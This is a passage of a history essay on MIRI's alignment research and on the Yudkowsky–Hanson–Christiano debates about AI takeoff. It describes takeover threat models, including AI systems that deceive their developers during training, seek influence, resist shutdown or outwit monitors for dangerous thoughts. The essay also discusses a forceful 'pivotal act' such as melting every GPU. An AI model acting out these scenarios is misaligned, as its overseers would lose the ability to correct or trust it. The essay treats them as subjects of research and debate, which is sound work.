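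This forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose a share in each of the ten possible values of a digit cost 30 cents. A trader could sell all ten for $3, pay out only $1, and repeat this with the next digit, so the algorithm has to lower the prices. Similarly, if statements of a certain form keep turning out to be true, some trader will buy them while they are cheap, and the prices will reflect the pattern long before anyone has proved it. The researchers also showed that the algorithm comes to trust its own future prices, a kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for purely logical agents.

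The algorithm could be programmed, but it would need far too much computing time to be usable. The theorems guarantee that its prices eventually become good, but they give no useful limit on how long this takes.

Soares admitted that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and said they weren't supposed to. He was excited because it was a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could have written down a few years earlier. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

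That is a fair account of what the result achieved, but it makes the programme hard to judge. Even after checking that the theorems are correct, other mathematicians can't easily tell whether being less confused about mathematical probability brings anyone closer to an AI that is safe to switch on.

### An AI with one job

Meanwhile, MIRI lowered its ambitions for what the AI would do. Coherent extrapolated volition had been a goal for an AI that would shape the whole future, so any mistake in it could be permanent. MIRI later turned to the idea of a "task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its operators. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* dates the deliberate switch to around 2016, though he isn't confident of the year.

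A task AGI would need to know far less about human values. An AI that designs a new material has to understand chemistry but needs to know little about what makes a good society. Its operators must still be able to stop and correct it, so the plan relied on corrigibility, which MIRI had just failed to achieve even in a toy model.

The task also had to be a pivotal act, meaning one that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. If one careful team built a safe AI and used it only to cure diseases, a careless team could still build a dangerous one the following year. The commenter imagined that after a pivotal act, a team of people, probably running as brain emulations, could take their time working on the full problem of friendliness.

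*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) described how MIRI saw its work fitting into a larger strategy, which it developed by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. MIRI thought humanity needed a stable period in which to think carefully about its future. Somebody first had to end the "acute risk period", during which any of several groups might cause extinction. This would require powerful new technology, which MIRI expected to come from a task AGI with the minimum abilities required. The project that built it would need good security, a commitment to the common good, and a real understanding of how its system worked.

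A participant in discussions at MIRI recalls people there considering an AI that would melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. When the participant suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, someone replied that the act had to be much bigger to "fix the game board".

Oliver Habryka thinks people often misread "pivotal act" as a polite name for taking over the world. He points out that an international ban on AI would also count as one, and says he works on pivotal acts all day. The idea is hard to object to when defined this broadly, but melting every GPU on Earth would require one group to overpower everyone else.

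Critch, who had worked on logical induction at MIRI, criticised the more forceful version in 2022. He argued that planning such an act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to disable its competitors' computers by force gives them and their governments good reason to fear it and race against it. Its staff must also get used to the idea of imposing their will on everyone else, which damages trust inside the company as well. Critch also thought it was too hasty to assume that the rest of the world would do nothing after seeing what powerful AI could do. He preferred that many institutions achieve the same safe outcome together.

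This objection resembles Hanson's complaint in 2008 that talk of total war encourages people to start one. It means that a plan for a pivotal act does harm from the day a group adopts it, but helps only if the group manages to build an AI that it can control. Someone who is nearly certain that humanity will otherwise die could still accept a good deal of conflict, so the objection doesn't refute the case for a pivotal act.

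### Building software in private

In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme alongside agent foundations. Until then, the only way it knew to speed up its work was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. It now thought good software engineers could help by building programs to test the researchers' intuitions. MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in Haskell, the programming language the team used for much of its code.

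MIRI's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers a little at a time to reduce errors. Soares thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them much more reliable. MIRI hoped to find new foundations that were as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It also wanted to make particular parts of thinking easy to inspect, and to experiment on alignment problems that nobody had yet put into software.

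Soares accepted that outsiders would probably see no practical use in this research. The new methods would not be able to classify images of cats any time soon, and they did not have to match ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency. It was therefore unclear what success would have changed, since a company racing to build general AI would have little reason to adopt a much less efficient method, however easy it was to inspect.

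In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them.

Soares worried that a better understanding of how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. Some discoveries carry no such danger. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks how large a rounding error might be, and nobody can use it to make a computer calculate faster. But probability theory, though it can't recognise a cat by itself, was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares didn't know which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and thought it could take years to find out.

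Researchers had also noticed that they avoided certain ideas because publishing them might be unsafe. They reported thinking more freely when they met privately and agreed not to share what was said. Secrecy would also save them the time they spent explaining half-finished ideas. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum member thought the policy quite sensible because it would help researchers concentrate.

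Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and would lose useful criticism from outside researchers, and donors would have less evidence that the work was worth supporting. He still expected the policy to speed up research overall. He also wrote that nobody on the team expected the new programme "to die soon".

### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 the team still reported steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the programme, and the leaders began looking for another plan.

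The programme did not obviously fail for lack of money. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone and spent slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

Soares offered three possible explanations for the programme's failure and did not choose between them. The team might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind the work might be wrong. He also said the researchers thought general AI might arrive before they finished at their current pace, so even a sound approach could be too slow to help.

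Critics had given their own reasons for doubt long before the programme ended. Karnofsky warned in 2012 that a theory written before anyone knew what general AI would look like might be useless. The reader who compared the 2013 paper to a study of the Chinese economy made much the same point. Both objections apply to the work on the Löbian obstacle, which concerned a kind of agent that nobody went on to build. They apply less well to the engineering programme, because its aim was to create a new kind of AI rather than to guess which kind others would build.

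Wei Dai's argument that a small team would miss hidden problems is harder to test, because the team gave up long before it had a system to run. Habryka suspects the confidential work may have been an attempt to build an aligned AI directly, but he admits he understands those years much less well than the rest of MIRI's history.

Outsiders are in an even worse position to judge why the project failed. Soares had justified the privacy policy partly by saying that early results weren't useful to other people. But without the code and the unpublished results, other people can't tell which of his three explanations is right, or whether somebody else should try again.

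The 2020 statement was about the programme begun in 2017, though it is sometimes read as an admission that all of MIRI's mathematics had failed. Work on agent foundations continued. That year Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy developed a theory of how to reason when the hypotheses you have considered may all be wrong. Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, was studying proposals for aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning.

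After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen, and they expected whatever they tried next to look unlike the research popular elsewhere.

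## 2016 to 2026: sudden or gradual takeoff, and how soon

While MIRI looked for an alternative to neural networks, AI companies used them to get results that few people expected so soon. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without any data from human games. Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their 2008 argument within days.

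### AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, no one project would race ahead, because each would need accumulated knowledge of every subject and many specialized parts from other companies. DeepMind discarded what people had learned about playing Go over centuries, replaced the earlier program's two neural networks with one, and got a stronger player.

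The speed impressed Yudkowsky too. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than every professional. In 2008 he had relied mostly on self-improvement to explain a sudden takeoff, but no Go program had redesigned itself. He admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its progress. He concluded that reality was more extreme than his own views.

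Hanson answered that nobody had disputed that AI could improve quickly at one task. As in 2008, he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, but programmers still solved most problems by combining tools in complicated ways. He had estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI as broadly capable as people might take centuries.

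Some readers thought the program was at least weak evidence against Hanson, and that he was treating it as none. Earlier game programs had needed a lot of built-in detail about the game, and this one did better without it. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if years of data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Hanson's own list of what would change his mind, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, included large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their design.

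### What Christiano meant by "slow"

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This prediction could be tested without relying on any theory of intelligence.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
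| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff in this sense would still mean growth of 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Growth would also speed up. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the four-year one would fit into another four years, though growth would have to hit some limit first. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo pointed out that it was still much faster than in any mainstream view, and he doubted that settling the argument would change much in AI safety work.

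Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as big an effect. People would therefore build and sell very powerful AIs before anyone built an incredibly powerful one, and the world would already be somewhat strange by then. He thought most technologies had developed like this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

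He thought the best argument for the other side was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If the slightly worse AI is like a chimpanzee, it won't be very useful, and the next step up will come as a shock. But evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly in AI than it had in apes.

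Two objections concern the test itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that the same curve can look smooth or sudden depending on the scale. World output over the last 10,000 years fits one accelerating trend, yet the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could develop slowly and still make output jump, because the part of the economy that AI drives may be too small to notice until just before it becomes the largest part.

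Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI accounts for a thousandth of the world economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. Total output grows by only 3.3 percent in the first year. Its first one-year doubling begins after about four and a half years, and in the four years before that, output grows by only about two-thirds. This economy fails Christiano's test even though output never jumps suddenly.

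Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, objected that economic output was the wrong measure to watch, because people could lose the ability to affect the outcome well before growth picked up.

### Losing control gradually

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described, in two parts, how a gradual takeoff could still end in AI takeover, even though people would have time to notice problems and fix them.

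The first part, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper," arises because developers train AI by rewarding results they can measure. It is easier to measure whether a customer bought something than whether it made her life better, and easier to count reported crimes than all crimes committed. As AI gets better at raising the numbers, companies and governments rely on it more, and the numbers improve while the things they were supposed to track get worse. People may see that something is wrong, but they depend on the same systems to investigate it, and most of the changes make somebody richer.

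In the second part, the "bang", training produces systems that seek influence. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes has a good reason to do well in training, because its developers will then use it more. Developers who test for good behaviour can't easily tell such a system from one that shares their aims. These systems could behave well for years while they take over more of the economy, and then fail together during a war or another crisis, when people can no longer manage without them.

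Neither part needs a single AI that outgrows the rest of the world in a week. Christiano thought a fast takeoff would make the danger worse, but he wanted a story without one so that people who rejected foom couldn't reject the whole risk along with it. The story does require people to keep failing over a long period in which they have time to act. Someone who expects regulators and customers to react to early harm, as Hanson did, will find it less convincing than someone who thinks competition will keep them from reacting.

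### The 2021 conversations

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds* and then argued with Christiano for several hours in a text chat. MIRI published the transcripts that autumn.

Yudkowsky expected economic output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no period of very fast growth beforehand.

One was about thresholds, and it returned to his example of Fermi's nuclear pile. A pile that almost worked surely existed, but only about an hour before the one that did. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He applied this to AI that hides its plans. A system that could conceal 95 percent of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, while one that could conceal everything might act. A small gain in ability would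 therefore produce a large change in behaviour, and people would see no smaller version first.

His other reason was bureaucracy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it. Similarly, an AI able to build a proper self-driving car might end the world some years before regulators approved the car. So the weaker systems in Christiano's scenario could exist without ever raising measured economic growth. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's view that he seems to have endorsed, the four-year doubling requires the right technology, people who choose to build it and then use it across the whole economy, favourable regulation, and several years in which nobody builds anything stronger.

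Christiano thought the speed of AI research was the important quantity. He expected AI to double the field's productivity at some point, and thought it might do so again six months later, and again three months after that. He saw no reason why productivity should be doubling every ten seconds, rather than every year, when AI overtook human researchers. He argued that if the system that ended the world could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, someone would have had a system years earlier that could do so in a month, and that system would have taken off first.

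AlphaGo did not worry him much. He thought Go programs had improved suddenly because a large laboratory took over a problem that lone programmers had been working on, and that nobody could repeat this in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars.

He also complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people like Christiano without predicting any himself. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if AI coding assistants stagnated for five years, or if they took a massive leap in two. This was honest about his uncertainty, but almost nothing the assistants did could have counted against him. Some of his evidence was also shaky. He remembered expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol, but a forum member found that two forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65 percent on the eve of the match.

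Christiano also made a specific forecast that proved wrong. He expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, but it did far better than most of them.

### The olympiad bet

They did find one disagreement that would be resolved soon, which was whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the hardest well-known contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at less than 8 percent and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16 percent. Forecasts on the site Metaculus for a similar question were then at about 8 percent, with a median date of 2039.

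No money changed hands. Christiano treated the bet as a transfer of credibility, measured in bits, where one bit means that an observer should double the weight given to one forecaster relative to the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability that Christiano did:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI won, Christiano would gain much less, since both had thought this likely:

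log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Three former medallists had marked the proofs for OpenAI. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces his announcement, in which he recalls forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on a much easier set of problems by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. Google published an official result two days later, and Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that its model had the same score on the same five problems. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

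Yudkowsky therefore won, though he had also thought gold unlikely. The result is only one bit of evidence, and both men had thought about the question for only a few hours. Christiano said before the result that most people in deep learning would probably have taken Yudkowsky's side, so the bet didn't test a view specific to MIRI.

Three years before the result, Christiano had also written down how a loss would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. But he said a loss would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems.

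*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the AI-measurement group Epoch AI, makes the result look even less sudden. A coach of the American team rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, with 50 meaning "brutal". The models solved five problems, all rated 25 or less, but neither found the right answer to the sixth, which was rated 50. In May a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest, and in March some ordinary models had seemed close to doing so. Epoch AI thought the advance was in reliability, since the models wrote five complete proofs with only one submission each.

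Yudkowsky still won the bet, because it compared 2025 with what people expected in 2021. Gold came sooner than Christiano expected, but it came by small steps, as he thought progress usually did. Forum members had often confused how soon an advance would come with how suddenly it would come.

### How soon

Yudkowsky had long discouraged people from waiting for a clear sign. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Three-quarters of people sitting alone reported it, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky thought nothing would do the same for AI, including expert opinion. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, only two years before they achieved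 it.

The essay shows that the lack of an alarm doesn't mean people have plenty of time. It gives no reason to think the time is short, and Yudkowsky said so.

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when someone could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. She based her estimates of the computing needed on biology. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who has lived thirty years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, has used about 10²⁴. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together used perhaps 10⁴¹. She gave weight to these and several figures in between, then estimated how quickly computers would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and company spending would grow. Her median estimate was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

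Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and programs use computation as differently as they use electricity, so the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and got a date around 2010. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of algorithm to make any such estimate wrong. He declined to give his own date, calling the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

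Yudkowsky was right that the range was enormous, since Cotra's highest figure was 10¹⁷ times her lowest. But she had shown how she reached her date, so other people could change an assumption and see how much the date changed, and she could revise it when the assumptions looked wrong. Readers could not correct Yudkowsky's estimate in the same way because he refused to give one.

Open Philanthropy later published a report by Tom Davidson that applied similar methods to the speed of takeoff. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with much more capable systems about a year later. The estimate was this short partly because he expected AI to automate AI research before most other work. Measuring takeoff from the point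 when AI could do 20 percent of AI research, he gave about a 10 percent chance that it would take less than one year and a 30 percent chance that it would take less than three.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, turned this into a month-by-month story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI to speed up its research. By early 2027 the AI programs better than any human, and research goes about four times as fast as it would with people alone. By that autumn research goes fifty times as fast, or about a year's progress every week. In one ending the company keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everybody. In the other the company slows down and switches to a system it can check, which leaves a small group of people with immense power.

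The scenario doesn't fit either side of the old debate very well. Hanson or Christiano could accept that takeoff lasts many months, that weaker systems come first and sell well, and that a rival in China is close behind. But most of the takeoff happens inside data centres before the wider economy has changed much, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the things they could measure had moved at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Stretching the whole scenario at that rate moves the arrival of superintelligence from late 2027 to the first half of 2029. This calculation is crude because progress depends on human researchers early in the scenario and on AI speeding up its own development later. The predictions for 2025 could be nearly right even if that feedback never starts, or wrong even if it does.

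AI can speed up AI research without creating feedback that sustains itself. Suppose a laboratory's AI doubles the speed of research after twelve months. If the next doubling takes six months, the one after takes three, and so on, all the doublings fit into two years. If ideas get harder to find and the next doublings take eighteen months and then twenty-seven, the AI is still extremely useful, but progress slows down. The first doubling looks the same in both cases. Hiring more people and buying more computers also accelerates research, so a figure for how much of the work AI does cannot distinguish the two cases. Estimates of k, the returns to intelligence, have the same problem.

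### The 2008 predictions, and whether the forums chose a side

Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on generality. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise and write simple programs without a separate module for each task. OpenAI had built it mainly by enlarging an existing design. This is much like the evidence the reader in 2017 had asked for. Hanson's guess that broad AI might be centuries away also looks less plausible now, and nobody has yet built the brain emulations he thought might come first.

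The evidence so far favours Hanson's view that no single project would leave the others behind. OpenAI and Google solved the same five olympiad problems, for the same score, in the same week, and Epoch AI mentions that Harmonic, a much smaller company, also solved them. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's and Lenat's emphasis on accumulated knowledge better than AlphaGo Zero did. Training them takes far more computing power than an ordinary desktop computer has, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that such a machine could run a human-level mind.

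None of this settles the question Yudkowsky cared about most, which is what happens once an AI does the designing. Human researchers designed AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and the olympiad models, so the success of those systems is weak evidence about it. He could also answer that rivals stay level only until one of them crosses the threshold.

Christiano's view that takeoff would be gradual certainly became respectable on the forums. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, though it called the question open. In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that effective altruists kept nodding along to essays like Christiano's, whatever he wrote in reply. But he was frustrated and was giving his impression of an overlapping movement, so his complaint doesn't establish the claim, sometimes made, that gradual takeoff became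 the majority view on the forums.

During the 2021 exchanges, Christiano put 70 percent on a soft takeoff and 30 percent on a hard one, and Kokotajlo put the reverse. Christiano had also said that an olympiad gold might move him to even odds. The answers depend on how a hard takeoff is defined. Kokotajlo's 70 percent used the ordinary, intuitive sense, and he said he would raise it to about 85 percent if the test was whether output doubled in four years before it doubled in one.

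## 2021 to 2025: why MIRI's leaders came to expect extinction

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main research project and had nothing to replace it. In November 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would have alignment researchers work on if he could direct them all. He first answered that he didn't know. He thought the situation looked extremely grim and saw no way out through hard work alone.

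On April 1, 2022, he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the forum, attributes three claims to him: humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work; people should still try to raise humanity's log odds of survival; and the way to do this was to think of it as dying with dignity.

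If p is the probability of survival, the log odds are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent roughly doubles the odds, which adds about one bit to the log odds. Raising it from 50 to 67 percent also adds about one bit. Log odds rank outcomes in the same order as probabilities, but they change how large an improvement looks, which matters to someone who expects years of work to add a tenth of a percentage point. The reply objected to the slogan as too depressing to work under.

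Because of the date, readers argued about how much of the post was a joke. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed a later comment explaining that only the title and one of the answers were jokes, and that expecting doom isn't a strategy. Yudkowsky had called AI dangerous for twenty years, but he had usually written as someone with a plan that might work. He now believed success was very unlikely whatever MIRI did.

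### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

Two months later, Yudkowsky (2022) gave his reasons in the 43 numbered points of *AGI Ruin*, which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought MIRI's critics were wrong to believe he wanted proofs of safety.

Yudkowsky also thought people could solve the problem in principle. He believed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thought alignment might have simple solutions, as neural networks did. For decades, most of them used a complicated function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that max(x, 0) worked much better. But he expected people to need the solutions to alignment before they had found them.

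Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. He argued that restraint by every large company would only delay the danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. He concluded that the first project would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped the others.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous wouldn't be enough. A sponge is perfectly safe, he wrote, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous AI. If a harmless AI could stop the rivals, people could presumably already stop them without its help. Since they can't, they would need an AI that finds plans they couldn't have found themselves, and they couldn't fully check those plans before carrying them out. He had asked for years for an example of an act that a safely weak AI could perform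 and that would stop the rivals. He thought nobody had named one because none exists.

AI developers have to run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if they make a bad enough mistake with the dangerous one, nobody will survive to correct it. Yudkowsky called the first run of such a system the "first critical try" and thought most of the danger came from it.

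The builders also can't train such a system by letting it act and correcting it after it kills its operators. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But an AI with a real chance of taking over faces a choice that it never faced in training. It might also have behaved well in training because it expected its developers to punish anything else. Yudkowsky guessed that this kind of deception would appear about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, in which case about half of them would appear only after the AI had started deceiving its developers.

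Even perfect behaviour in training would not show that an AI had the right goal. This is the inner alignment problem, and Yudkowsky thought no known training method solved it. Training corrects false beliefs fairly well. If an AI expects a bridge to hold and the bridge collapses, the error is obvious and training reduces it. But an AI that wants to help people and one that wants high ratings from them would both get high ratings, so training does not favour the first. The raters also make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learned exactly what they reward would learn those mistakes.

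Developers might instead look inside the system for bad intentions. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew how to read a neural network well enough to tell whether it was planning to kill people. Even if developers had a detector for dangerous thoughts, he argued, training the system until the detector found none would make such thoughts both rarer and harder to detect.

Yudkowsky now considered coherent extrapolated volition far too complicated as a goal to teach an AI on the first try. He thought building an AI that merely accepts correction was slightly more feasible but still hard, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. He compared it to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to make a special exception and answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer on the training problems but still apply ordinary arithmetic to new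 ones.

### Christiano on learning before it is too late

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that training an AI to get reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants reward. But he thought Yudkowsky was far more confident in his conclusions than his arguments justified.

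Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. He complained that Yudkowsky conflated the two claims. He argued that researchers can create small examples of an AI that deceives its developers and see which remedies work. He thought the other problems that deception might hide make little difference to the overall odds, because researchers who never solve deception will lose anyway, and those who solve it can then study the problems it was hiding.

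He worried more about institutions than about the science. He thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

Christiano also rejected the idea that an AI would develop in safe conditions and then suddenly become far more intelligent. He argued that developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. Since they reward impressive results, training should also weed out systems that hide their abilities, and an AI able to build nanotechnology should come after one that did something slightly less impressive.

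This is a good answer to the claim that people will get no warning, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's point about opportunity. Even if a system improves a little each month and is trained throughout, there will still be a first month in which it could succeed at taking over. Its training before then will contain no examples of how it behaves when it has a real chance to do so.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether AI could help with alignment research. Christiano expected AI to suggest ideas and find flaws in them long before it could double the speed of AI research. By the time it could double that speed, he thought, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He thought people could check much of this work, because in almost every field it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. Yudkowsky thought an AI clever enough to be useful could fool the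 people checking it, but Christiano saw no reason why an AI trained mainly for research should become superhuman at manipulation before it became useful.

If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's dilemma about weak AI is much weaker. Thousands of cheap, fast systems could be very useful even if none of them understood more than a good human researcher. They could advance alignment research and demonstrate the danger convincingly enough for others to act, so no single act would have to save the world. Christiano thought that looking for such an act led to unrealistic plans, and that governments would correctly see a company preparing one as a threat to their existence.

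But faster research helps only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose alignment would take twenty more years at the present pace and a dangerous superintelligence would take ten. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes ten years and the superintelligence takes five, so the superintelligence still arrives first. Christiano granted that help from AI doesn't make the problem go away. He claimed only that it undermines the argument that self-improvement will quickly produce a lethal AI while alignment research makes no progress.

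Christiano also doubted that MIRI's experience showed much. *AGI Ruin* cites MIRI's failure to describe an agent that would let people shut it down. Christiano replied that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve, and that society as a whole had put very little work into alignment. He also had little confidence in Yudkowsky's forecasting record, because Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

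One commenter said they had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, much of which matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. Another commenter, who had debated Yudkowsky, thought he would find his central ideas easier to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence.

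### The sharp left turn

A few days after *AGI Ruin*, Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, explained more specifically how good behaviour might fail to carry over. He predicted that at some point an AI would become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He called this change the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the AI's good behaviour would not continue after it.

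He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games. The AI pursues goals its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The company decides alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more general. It keeps its skills but starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving its operators when that is useful.

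Soares thought skills would last because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. These lessons share a simple structure, just as arithmetic is the same whether you count apples or coins. A system that drifts towards this structure gets better at nearly everything. But the structure doesn't determine what the system uses its skills for, and no similar force pulls its goals towards what people want. Accepting shutdown also gets in the way of almost any goal, so a system that reasons better will find more reasons not to accept it.

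His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread an animal's genes, including our ancestors' hunger and sexual desire. People eventually became intelligent enough to understand what selection had favoured, but they did not start wanting it. They invented condoms, and they still eat good food because they like it. Yudkowsky had used the same example, and added that only after people had been farming for thousands of years did a burst of new technology, including contraception, separate what they wanted from what selection favoured.

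This was an important change from 2008, when Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap mainly because an AI could redesign itself. Soares said the sharp left turn didn't require self-redesign, since humans became far more capable than every other animal without being able to redesign their brains.

Soares was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts of alignment, not because he considered it unusually difficult as a scientific problem. In a follow-up, he went through current research proposals and explained why he thought they neglected the hard part he had described. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence of his argument, says that many people in the field missed the mechanism in his original post and took him to be reporting that AI systems' abilities had so far generalised better than their alignment.

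He admitted that his theory was awkward because it predicted good results on moral tests before the sharp left turn. A language model that answered moral questions well would therefore not reassure him, and people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing an AI pass some threshold of ability without the turn. He could not say in advance what that threshold would be, so the theory is hard for anyone else to test.

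A commenter on the post asked why skill at science and stubborn pursuit of a goal should arrive together, even if they share a deep structure. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but when people learned to produce huge amounts of energy in the Industrial Revolution, they did not soon produce huge amounts of matter, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. If AI can do superhuman science well before it resists correction, people could use it to work on alignment in the meantime.

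### Is evolution the right comparison?

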